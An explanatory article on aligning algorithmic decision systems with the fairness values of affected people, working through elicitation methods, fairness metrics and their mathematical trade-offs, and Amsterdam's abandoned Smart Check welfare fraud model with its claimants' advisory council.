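# Aligning AI decisions with the values of the people they affect: methods and limits for fairness

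## What is aligned, with whom, and how fairness is measured

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to people's values. Much of the research concerns chatbots and autonomous agents, but the same problem arises with software that helps banks decide on loans, employers choose whom to interview, hospitals allocate kidneys and welfare offices pick files to investigate. In those settings, fairness is the value most often in dispute. Researchers and some public bodies have tried to make such systems follow ordinary people's views of fairness by asking people, combining their answers and building the result into the model.

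Aligning AI decisions with people's values is complicated because several parties have a stake in each decision and want different things from it. Fairness also has many mathematical definitions. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 109 proposed measures, more than 20 of which are in wide use.

### One loan and the people around it

In *Negotiating AI fairness*, Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas (2025) presented a case to survey respondents from groups at risk of discrimination. In this case, a divorced man close to retirement applies for a loan, and the bank's AI system turns him down because it treats his age as a risk factor.

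The system has several stakeholders. The loan officer who reads its recommendation is the end-user, the person who operates an AI system or receives its output. The man is the decision subject, the person the decision is about, and he may never use the software. The bank bought the system and bears the losses if borrowers default. The public wants solvent banks, and its legislators have made age a protected feature, meaning that discrimination law restricts decisions based on it.

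One expert whom Gibin and colleagues interviewed had run workshops with lenders and with people whom a lending system might affect. The lenders wanted the AI to be systematic, while the clients wanted it to be compassionate and to consider their personal history. Their disagreement is partly about money, but both positions are also recognisable ideas of fairness, and a system that fully satisfies one will often violate the other.

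It matters whom a system is aligned with because its user is not always the person it affects. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe eats the result, but when a loan officer uses AI to decide on an application, the applicant lives with the refusal. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a system perfectly aligned with the organisation that runs it can still do harm when that organisation's goals conflict with other people's. Which stakeholder should prevail is a political question that modelling techniques cannot settle.

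### Values, preferences and judgements

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) defines values as the abstract motivations behind people's opinions and actions. A single value, such as "need should count", rarely settles a case, because the same person may also believe that lenders should be prudent, and people rank their values differently in different situations. In the paper's example, someone who normally puts freedom above safety reverses the two in a pandemic.

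A preference is only a ranking of two options, such as lending to the man near retirement rather than to a 30-year-old with the same income. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the concept "thin" because it conveys only that one option is better. A judgement applies a standard to a single case, as when someone looks at the man's file and calls the refusal unfair.

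Edelman and colleagues object that preference data in general records what people choose but not why. Suppose two people both prefer an older man's loan application to another applicant's, one because his roof leaks and he needs the money more, the other because he has repaid his debts on time for thirty years. A database of preferences records the same answer for both. If a third applicant had an urgent need but no credit history, the two would disagree, and nobody could have predicted this from their recorded choices.

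With enough comparisons in which need and credit history vary independently, people's reasons begin to show up as statistical weights. But someone has to choose the comparisons, and a designer who never varies need will not discover that it matters. Edelman and colleagues point out that this choice already requires a theory of what people might care about.

The wording of the question also matters. Researchers learn about the applicant's own welfare when they ask whether he would like the loan, and about a standard he might apply to anyone when they ask whether the refusal was fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that alignment work often pools these different kinds of answers under the single label "preference".

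### Elicitation, aggregation and building in

Aligning a decision system with people's values takes three steps. Elicitation gets the values into a usable form through ratings, choices between options, written rules or discussion. Aggregation combines the views of several people into one rule or model. The developer then builds the result into the system that makes the decisions.

Liscio and colleagues divide the early part further, into identifying the relevant values, estimating how each person ranks them, and aggregating those rankings. They prefer to infer values from people's choices and the reasons they give, because direct questionnaires tend to produce incomplete and hypothetical answers. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this scheme does not cover learning how well a particular decision serves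 a value. For example, a lender may know that people care about need but not know whether a particular loan would meet one.

*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) uses a lending experiment to show how aggregating values and building them into a system fit together. The system could grant a loan, grant a lower amount or refuse, and the borrower could repay fully, partly or not at all. The bank, the applicant and the regulator each had a reward function that scored every pairing of action and outcome from 0 to 1. A separate model predicted each outcome's probability. Multiplying each outcome's reward by its probability and adding the results gives a party's expected reward for an action. For example, the bank's reward for granting the full loan might be 0.8 if the borrower repays fully, 0.1 if he repays partly and 0 if he repays nothing. If the probabilities of those outcomes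 are 60%, 20% and 20%, the bank's expected reward is (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.50.

With invented figures for all three parties, one application might look like this:

| Action | Bank | Applicant | Regulator | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant in full | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 2.10 | 0.50 |
| Grant a lower amount | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.85 | 0.60 |
| Refuse | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

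A rule that maximises the sum selects the full loan. The maximin rule, which picks the action whose worst-off party does best, selects the lower amount. The parties' values are identical in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the aggregation rule. Maximin is also easy to manipulate. If the applicant pretends to value the lower amount at 0.40, the lowest figure in that row falls below 0.50 and he gets the full loan. Liscio and colleagues note that a single misreport can change the outcome under egalitarian rules generally, and Vineis and colleagues assume that everyone answers honestly.

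When Vineis and colleagues tested their framework on real loan data, strategies that only predicted repayment did well on accuracy but worse on equal treatment of groups, while the compromise rules did better across the whole range of measures. This is encouraging for the compromise rules, but it is no evidence about eliciting people's values, because the researchers wrote the reward functions themselves, using stereotyped ideas of what each party wants plus random noise. The framework also picks a compromise rule by a weighted score over several measures, so whoever sets the weights has much of the power over which rule is chosen.

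Developers can build values into a model in several ways. When a lay participant called a loan decision unfair, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, flipped that application's label (its recorded outcome) and retrained the model on it. They also let participants change how heavily the model weights income, age and other features. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, impose a fairness criterion as a constraint on decisions. They leave the trained model unchanged and adjust each group's cut-off score to meet the criterion with as few errors as possible. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024), in *EARN Fairness*, asked 18 stakeholders, all potential credit applicants, to choose the criterion. Chatbot developers mostly train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then use its scores to train the chatbot.

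### From pairwise choices to a score

Reward models and several systems for allocating scarce goods are based on pairwise comparisons, in which people choose the better of two options. Because people answer inconsistently, researchers usually fit a probabilistic model of their choices rather than look for a strict ranking.

In the usual version, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, every option has a positive number called its strength. The chance that a respondent chooses option i over option j is

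$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}$$

where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the two strengths. With strengths 3 and 1, the stronger option wins 3/(3+1) = 75% of the time. Strengths of 30 and 10 give the same answer, since only the ratio counts.

Fitting the model means estimating strengths from respondents' answers. Suppose respondents favour Ana over Ben in 75 of 100 comparisons, and Ben over Carl in 60 of 100. If Ben's strength is set at 1, Ana's must be 3 and Carl's two thirds, because 1/(1 + 2/3) = 60%. The model then predicts that Ana would beat Carl about 82% of the time, although nobody has compared them. If researchers later ask for that comparison and only 55 of 100 respondents choose Ana, no set of strengths reproduces all three results. The fitting procedure then finds the strengths that make the full set of answers most probable.

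There are too many real applicants to give each their own strength, so researchers compute it from features, for instance using a weighted sum of need and repayment record. In the form that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as standard in AI alignment, the probability of a choice is proportional to $\exp(\beta U)$, where $U$ is the option's utility (here, the weighted sum) and $\beta$ measures how reliably people pick the better option. At $\beta = 0$ each option is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows people get closer to always choosing the option with higher utility. Setting $w = \exp(\beta U)$ gives the formula above. Researchers then interpret the fitted weights on need and repayment record as people's values.

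A 75% result could come from a population in which everyone leans towards Ana but sometimes wavers, or from one in which three quarters of people always choose Ana and a quarter always choose Ben. Pooled data give the same strengths in both cases, but a lender who cares about fairness would want to know whether a quarter of the public firmly disagrees. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people's errors are often systematic, as when the framing of a question changes the answer. They also note that some options are so different that a person cannot say which is better, though a forced choice between them still produces a number.

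### Fairness metrics, worked on 200 applicants

A fairness metric is a number that measures how differently a model treats groups or individuals. For example, a hypothetical lender has 200 applicants, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. The lender uses a model to predict who will default and refuses everyone the model flags.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, accepted | 72 | 45 |
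| Would repay, refused | 8 | 15 |
| Would default, accepted | 8 | 5 |
| Would default, refused | 12 | 35 |

The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the predicted property. For default it is 20% in group A and 40% in group B. (A real lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so half of this table would be guesswork.) These counts yield the common group measures, each of which calls for equal percentages in the two groups:

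| Measure | Share | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | accepted, among all applicants | 80/100 = 80% | 50/100 = 50% |
| Equal opportunity | accepted, among those who would repay | 72/80 = 90% | 45/60 = 75% |
| False positive rate | refused, among those who would repay | 8/80 = 10% | 15/60 = 25% |
| False discovery rate | would repay, among those refused | 8/20 = 40% | 15/50 = 30% |
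| Predictive equality | accepted, among those who would default | 8/20 = 40% | 5/40 = 12.5% |
| Outcome test | would repay, among those accepted | 72/80 = 90% | 45/50 = 90% |

Demographic parity depends only on who gets the loan. The demographic parity ratio is the lowest group acceptance rate divided by the highest, here 50/80 = 0.625. Luo and colleagues (2026) report that practitioners often set the minimum at 0.8, based on a rule in US law, or allow a gap of up to ten percentage points. This lender fails both tests and would have to accept 14 more people from group B to reach 0.8.

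Hardt and colleagues criticise the measure because a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in group A and handing out 80 loans at random in group B. A model that never made a mistake would also fail, because it would accept 80 people from group A and 60 from group B, a ratio of 0.75, which is below the threshold. They propose equal opportunity instead, under which people who would repay get loans at the same rate in every group. A perfect model always meets this standard. However, the records used to judge outcomes such as repayment can themselves be products of unfair treatment. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give the example of arrest records, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who breaks the law.

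The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse because both are based on the number of people wrongly refused, 8 in group A and 15 in group B. The first divides that number by everyone who would repay, and the second by everyone refused. People who would repay are more than twice as likely to be refused in group B as in group A (25% against 10%), but a given refusal is more likely to be a mistake in group A (40% against 30%). Advocates for either group could therefore cite a correct figure to support their complaint.

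The meaning of these error rates also depends on which prediction counts as "positive". In the table, it is a flag for default, much as a fraud model flags a file for investigation. The false positive rate is therefore the complement of the acceptance rate used in equal opportunity: if 10% of applicants who would repay are refused, 90% are accepted. Lending studies often treat acceptance as the positive result. Under that convention, predictive equality compares false positive rates, and the outcome test uses the share of accepted applicants who repay, which is 100% minus the false discovery rate. Equalised odds requires both equal opportunity and predictive equality. Conditional statistical parity is demographic parity among applicants who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as the size of the loan.

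The hypothetical lender passes the outcome test exactly but fails all the others. Kusner and colleagues note that such criteria can be incompatible, so a lender who closes one gap may be unable to avoid another.

Group rates can hide unfairness to individuals, and the counts in the table are not enough to detect it. Consistency measures how similar the decisions are for similar people. Taka and colleagues compare each applicant with the five most similar ones. If the lender accepts an applicant and four of her five nearest neighbours, the gap between her decision and their average is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Consistency is 1 minus the average gap across all applicants. If 150 of the 200 applicants matched their neighbours completely and the other 50 each had a gap of 0.6, the average gap would be 0.15 and consistency would be 0.85. The result depends on which applicants count as similar, and someone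 has to decide that.

Luo and colleagues (2026) call a decision counterfactually fair if it stays the same when only a protected feature of the person is changed. The lender could test this by switching the group label on all 200 files and running the model again; if 190 decisions stayed the same, the score would be 95%. The original definition by Kusner and colleagues is stricter because it also changes whatever the protected feature has caused. In their example, drivers of one race prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else, so an insurer that charges more for red cars treats them unfairly even if it never records race. A high score on the simple switching test is weak evidence of fairness, because a lender that deletes the group column automatically scores 100%, even if its model still uses features that group membership influences.

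### Fair outcomes and fair procedure

All these metrics concern outcomes. Procedural fairness depends on which facts the lender uses to reach a decision and whether it applies its rules properly. Researchers also discuss interactional fairness, which depends on whether people feel respected and understand what they have been told. Luo and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers mostly measure outcome fairness and that standard metrics for procedural fairness remain scarce.

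The group metrics cannot detect a bad procedure. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they depend only on the decisions, the true outcomes and group membership. One lender might rely on repayment history and another on marital status, and both could produce exactly the counts in the table above, even though the divorced applicant would have good reason to object to the second lender.

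A migrant in a workshop run by Gibin and colleagues felt that "it's not fair that AI is judging" at all. The experts they interviewed asked for things that rates don't measure: a human who keeps real authority over the decision, an explanation of the refusal in language the applicant can understand, and a way to appeal.

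## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare fraud model

The city of Amsterdam had to choose between fairness metrics for real applicants. Between 2019 and 2023 its welfare department developed Smart Check, a machine-learning model that flagged social assistance applications for closer inspection. The city chose a metric, tested the model against it, corrected the bias it found and asked a council of benefit recipients for advice. The council advised the city to stop, but the city continued for another twenty months, until a live pilot showed bias against groups that the first version had favoured.

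Most of the published figures come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. In early 2023 the newsroom asked the city for its code and documents, and the city handed them over at once. Privacy law kept the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests, and city staff ran them and sent back totals. The arrangement depended on trust, and when staff re-ran parts of the analysis, they could not fully reproduce their own earlier results. Outsiders rarely get even this much access. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations exist of AI systems that governments use.

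### What Smart Check was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for benefits, a caseworker checks the application and can pass a suspicious one to the city's investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. The applicant may also have to wait longer for the money. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

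Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer cases, find problems in a larger share of those cases, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its own staff. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 residents spared from debt collection, since people who receive benefits in error may later have to pay them back.

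Officials knew the risks. The national government had used an algorithm to profile parents who claimed childcare benefits, and authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Most were migrants or migrants' children. The cabinet resigned over the affair in 2021. Amsterdam itself had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted gender, neighbourhood and parenthood as risk factors.

The new model was an explainable boosting machine, which computes its score largely by adding a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see which features raised or lowered an application's score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. Applications that scored above 0.56 were investigated further.

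A high score flagged an application for human review and did not mean a refusal. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application merited investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit.

The training data were weaker than the design. The city used about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of them labelled "investigation-worthy". In practice, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the benefit population, so the training data heavily overrepresented such cases. The labels were also staff judgements, and the city admitted that they left room for subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect migrants, the model could learn to flag migrants too often based on features that correlate with migration, even with nationality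 removed.

### The city's choice of metric

The city decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of applicants in every group. If 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch people apply, the model should send equal numbers of each into a needless investigation. Lighthouse calls this measure the false positive share. Unlike the false positive rate, it uses the whole group as its denominator.

Officials chose this measure because of how a groundless investigation affects the person investigated. They rejected the false discovery rate (the share of flags that are wrong) because they thought it focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

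*The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), a manual on building fair models, describes a practical advantage of the false positive share. Investigators learn whether the people they investigate did anything wrong, but they seldom learn how many of the others should have been investigated. The city can compute the false positive share without knowing this, because it needs only the number of wrong flags and the size of the group.

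The handbook also contains a decision tree for choosing a metric. If the developer trusts the labels and the intervention can harm people, the tree leads to error measures such as the one used for Smart Check. If the developer doesn't trust the labels, it leads to counterfactual fairness. Given what the city had conceded about its labels, counterfactual fairness was also a reasonable choice, although according to the handbook, people seldom agree on the causal model it requires.

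To test the first version, the city ran it on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse published these results by nationality:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (the city's metric) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
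| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

By the city's metric, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The false discovery rate was the only metric that was worse for Dutch applicants.

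The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before they automate a task. The caseworkers had the opposite bias to the model, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Judging by these totals, the model was therefore not simply reproducing the caseworkers' bias.

### Correcting the data

The developers turned to reweighting, which changes how much each training example counts. Suppose, with invented figures, that the data hold 100 files from people with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 from people with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled investigation-worthy. The developers count each of the 40 as 1.25 files and each of the 60 as 0.83. Among the remaining files, they count each of the 60 Western ones as 0.83 and each of the 40 non-Western ones as 1.25. Each group then has a weighted total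 of 50 files labelled investigation-worthy and 50 that are not. A feature that mainly reveals nationality no longer helps the model predict the label, so training gives it less influence.

Amsterdam adjusted its weights in these directions, and the method worked on the metric the city had chosen. Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrong flags. The model also appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, took the result as permission to continue.

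But the developers had corrected only for nationality. Men were still as likely as before to be wrongly flagged. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the gap widened after the correction. The city later said it had not included parental status in its bias analysis.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that equal figures for migrants as a whole could hide unfairness to migrant women, and that a correction for migrant women could hide unfairness to those in certain postal codes. Each further split leaves fewer people in each group, which makes any bias harder to detect. His objection applies to every group metric, and testing more groups reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

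### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications as they came in. Lighthouse reports that the pilot ran from June to August, while the city says on its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, that it started in April.

The bias had reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. This resembled the pattern the city had found among its caseworkers. The model also missed its practical targets. The number of investigations rose, and according to Lighthouse, the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed.

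Lighthouse suspects that the model flagged too many applications because the 0.56 threshold was too low for a population with far fewer problem files than the training data. It has no comparable explanation for the reversal. Reweighting removes an association from past data, but the correction may be too large or too small for next year's applicants. Chance may also have contributed, since splitting 1,600 applications by sex or nationality leaves few wrong flags in each group.

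The city judged the pilot less harshly in its final evaluation, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. These findings are hard to reconcile with Lighthouse's account. Lighthouse adds that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two side by side, which makes any claim of improvement difficult to check.

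De Koning and others on the team wanted about another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the member of the city's executive responsible for social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. The city had made ruling out discrimination a condition for continuing, and it could not do so. The elected city council agreed to stop on 17 April 2024. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports' shorter summary of the investigation, says the pilot ended in the autumn of 2024, but Lighthouse's detailed analysis and the city's account both give November 2023.

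The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to doing the screening, though the city had by then measured their bias and not corrected it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this hard to accept because the city was choosing to return to a process that was also known to be unfair.

### Why the metrics could not all agree

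Reweighting narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, but Lighthouse found that the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. Some of that conflict follows from arithmetic, as the first model's figures show.

For every 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flags 346, of whom 209 merit investigation and 137 do not. Those 137 are 25.86% of all the applicants who do not merit investigation (the false positive rate), so that group numbers about 530. The remaining 470 do merit it, a base rate of 47%, and the model flags 209 of them, or 44%. The same calculation for non-Dutch applicants gives a base rate of 60%, and the model flags 59% of those who merit investigation.

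These rates reflect the files used in the test and the judgements of the staff who labelled them. They are very unlikely to be the rates among all applicants, given how few people caseworkers flagged.

To get the general rule, let $p$ be a group's base rate, TPR the share of true cases that the model catches, FPR the false positive rate and FDR the false discovery rate. In a group of $N$ people there are $pN$ true cases, so the number of correct flags is

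$$TP = TPR \times pN$$

Since the FDR is the wrong share of all flags, there are FDR/(1 − FDR) wrong flags for every correct one:

$$FP = \frac{FDR}{1-FDR} \times TPR \times pN$$

Dividing by the $(1-p)N$ people who did not merit investigation gives the false positive rate:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{FDR}{1-FDR} \times TPR$$

For Dutch applicants the three factors are about 0.89, 0.66 and 0.44, which multiply to 26%. For non-Dutch applicants they are 1.48, 0.50 and 0.59, which multiply to 44%. Both products match the published rates.

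Suppose a better-balanced model caught half of the true cases in each group, and 36% of its flags in each group were wrong. The second and third factors would then be the same for both groups, and only the first would differ. The false positive rate would be 25% for Dutch applicants and 42% for non-Dutch applicants. No adjustment can remove that difference while the base rates differ and the other two quantities are equal.

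Chouldechova (2017) published this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* and concluded that when base rates differ, a model whose flags are equally reliable in both groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. (The false negative rate is the share of true cases that the model misses, or 1 − TPR.) Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan independently proved a closely related result for risk scores. The usual exceptions, restated in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), are equal base rates and a perfect model. Strictly, the model can miss some true cases as long as it never flags anyone wrongly, since its false discovery and false positive rates are then zero in both groups.

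Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true because the groups reoffended at different rates in the data, 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

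The theorem shows only that an imperfect model cannot equalize false positive rates, false discovery rates and the shares flagged all at once. Better predictions can still improve several of these metrics together. Lighthouse goes further, calling the trade-off mathematically guaranteed and writing that less bias in false positive rates will invariably mean more bias in false discovery rates or in the shares flagged. A perfect model is a counterexample because it would close the gaps in both error measures and reduce the gap in the share flagged from 18 percentage points to 13, the difference in base rates.

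It also does not rule out equal false positive rates together with equal false discovery rates, provided that the model catches a different share of the true cases in each group. But to give non-Dutch applicants the same false positive rate (25.86%) and false discovery rate (39.60%) as Dutch applicants, the model would have to catch only 27% of the true cases among them. It would then flag non-Dutch applicants who merited investigation about as often as those who did not, which is little better than choosing files at random.

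*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that in pretrial detention, too, worse predictions can sometimes lower a group's false positive rate, but the court then detains defendants who are "simply unlucky" rather than those who pose the most risk.

Separate thresholds for each group are another way to equalise error rates. In a simulation of 20,000 people, with base rates of 50% in one group and 30% in the other, *Data Governance* lowered the second group's threshold until both groups had a false positive rate of 26.9%. But people with the same score can then be treated differently depending on their group. To use this method, Amsterdam would have had to consult each applicant's nationality, which it had kept out of the model.

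The city's own metric also has this problem. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that did not merit investigation, which was 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the city would have met its target, but applicants who did not merit investigation would have had a 28% chance of being flagged if they were Dutch and a 37% chance if they were not.

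Whether that remaining gap is unfair is disputed. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that it is not unfair in itself. A blameless person in the group with the higher rate may object that they faced a greater risk of error, but the paper replies that this confuses a person's risk with a statistic about the group. When base rates differ between groups, a procedure that treats everyone's evidence alike will usually produce different false positive rates. Evidence of unfairness would instead be a stricter threshold for one group, or scores that mean different things in different groups.

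This defence is persuasive where the base rates are facts, but in Amsterdam they partly reflected caseworkers' judgement. The 60% base rate for non-Dutch applicants may include people whom staff had labelled too readily. If so, the false discovery rate of 33% for this group was too low, because the test counted some wrong flags as right. The identity holds for any labels, so it cannot be used to check whether they are fair.

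### The Participation Council's advice

The people whom Smart Check would assess had a formal voice through the Participation Council. The City of Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the regulation that created the council, allowed up to 15 members and reserved at least a third of the seats for claimants themselves. Organisations that represent claimants, including trade unions, could fill the rest. The council could advise on how welfare policy was prepared, carried out and evaluated, whether or not the city had asked. The city's executive had to consider that advice explicitly but did not have to follow it. One of the council's stated aims was to widen public support for how the city carried out the law.

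City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021. They explained its purpose, its data and variables, the bias analysis and how it would change casework, and took questions. Then they asked for formal advice on using the algorithm. Officials chose the fairness metric themselves, although in the handbook the city recommends discussing what fairness means with a representative sample of the people affected.

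After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to drop the project. It wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered using age as a risk factor discriminatory, and objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also called processing every applicant's data disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

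The base rate matters here too. If 30 applications in 1,000 had a real problem and the first model kept the error rates it had for Dutch applicants, it would catch 13 of the 30 and wrongly flag about 250 of the other 970, so around 95% of its flags would be mistakes. This estimate is rough, because "investigation-worthy" covers more than fraud and the city could have raised the threshold. The pilot went much better than this. Still, when a problem is rare, most screening tools produce a larger share of mistaken flags than they do on a balanced test set, and the council had understood this.

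A better fairness score would have answered only part of the council's case, because reweighting can reduce discrimination between groups but every applicant's data would still have gone through the model. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) makes a similar argument against risk profiling in general and adds that profiling endangers the right to a fair trial and the presumption of innocence. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews algorithms for government ministries, would allow risk profiling of welfare recipients, but only under strictly defined conditions.

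Some of the resistance came from experience. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, said of the model, "We distrusted it from the start." Henk Kroon, who assists claimants at a welfare union, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" and that applicants would find errors harder to correct. De Koning doubted that any version would have won the council over, because he thought its members were too emotional about the benefit system and too afraid of another scandal.

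### Consultation without a veto

Developers acted on part of the advice by reducing the number of variables and removing age, but the city did not accept the main recommendation. In May 2022, two months after the council's letter, the analytics team ran the bias test that revealed the first model's problems. A year later, the model was screening live applications.

Sloane and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call the danger in such arrangements "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation is work when people's data or labour feeds a model, often without consent or pay. A focus group that gives its preferences once is an example of consultation. In participation as justice, as *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) summarises it, communities have a lasting relationship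 with the developers and help to decide whether a model should exist at all.

Smart Check's process was consultation by this classification, though a serious form of it, with several meetings and a written opinion. The council could say that the model should not exist, but the executive decided how much that opinion counted. Critics of consultation without a veto argue that it lets the developer use the advice that improves the product, set aside the advice that would end it, and later cite the consultation as a sign of legitimacy. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) reports a related worry that companies co-opt participatory work.

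Amsterdam offers some evidence for that reading. The city's research platform records that the council had wanted the project stopped, then says that participation "played a crucial role" in the development and presents the changed variables as its result. De Zwart thought the wider set of safeguards had a similar effect. He said the city had used every tool recommended for responsible AI and had still gone ahead with what he considered a fundamentally bad idea.

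The city can reasonably reply that Smart Check was still under development when the council gave its opinion, and that the advice did change it. A veto would have let 15 unelected people overrule officials who answer to an elected council and must also consider taxpayers and the claimants whom a better system might spare an investigation. Stopping in March 2022 would also have prevented the later tests. Without them, the city might not have learned that its caseworkers wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals, although it could have studied the caseworkers without building a model. The project did end, partly because of the concern about discrimination that the council had raised. According to the platform, the elected council's concerns reflected those of the claimants' representatives.

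That appeal to elected politicians would be stronger if they had been involved earlier. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, when the pilot was about to begin and a year after the claimants' council had stated its opposition. She thought the city was informing the elected members rather than asking them to vote. They later voted to confirm Groot Wassink's decision to stop. He said he stopped because the pilot had not ruled out discrimination, which left open whether the city may run every applicant's data through a fraud model if the metrics are good.

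The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, soon after the project ended. In the City of Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), the city said an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly. The decision does not connect this to Smart Check. A year later the city created a successor with six to twelve members through the City of Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). The new regulation barred members of the old council from joining so that others could have a turn, and it promised more staff support. As before, the executive must expressly weigh the council's advice but may decide otherwise.

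## Welfare claimants, the wider public and whose values count

The claimants' council that opposed Smart Check had at most fifteen members, so nobody could tell whether other claimants or the wider public shared its view. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom a narrower question: how many extra wrongful refusals would they accept in return for faster benefit decisions? They compared claimants' answers with everyone else's.

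### Speed against wrongful refusals

The first survey, in February 2022, covered 987 Americans who matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity. About 20% were claiming benefits. Participants read that public servants take eight weeks on average to handle an application, and that an AI program would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly refuse 5% to 30% more applicants. For each of the 36 combinations of speed and error, they marked a preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). About half answered from their own position, and the rest answered as they thought the other group would.

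In the American survey, among people answering for themselves, a one-week cut in waiting time raised support for the AI program enough to offset a rise of 2.4 percentage points in wrongful refusals. In the second survey, of 1,462 people in the UK, a one-week cut offset a rise of 5 points. That survey concerned Universal Credit, a benefit for low-income households that 48% of the participants were claiming. People in both countries accepted roughly 0.2 points of error for each 1% cut in waiting time, since the normal wait was four weeks in the British survey and eight in the American one.

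These rates do not show that people consent to the use of the AI program. When it was as fast and as accurate as a public servant, the average British answer was 45.4, slightly in favour of the human. A person who starts at 45 and considers one week a fair exchange for 5 points of error stays at 45 after the exchange, and so still prefers the public servant.

Claimants gave the AI program lower scores than non-claimants for every combination in both surveys. The average gap was 5.9 points on the 100-point scale in the US and 5.7 in the UK. The wording may explain some of the gap, because claimants judged "your" application while non-claimants judged the application of someone else in their city.

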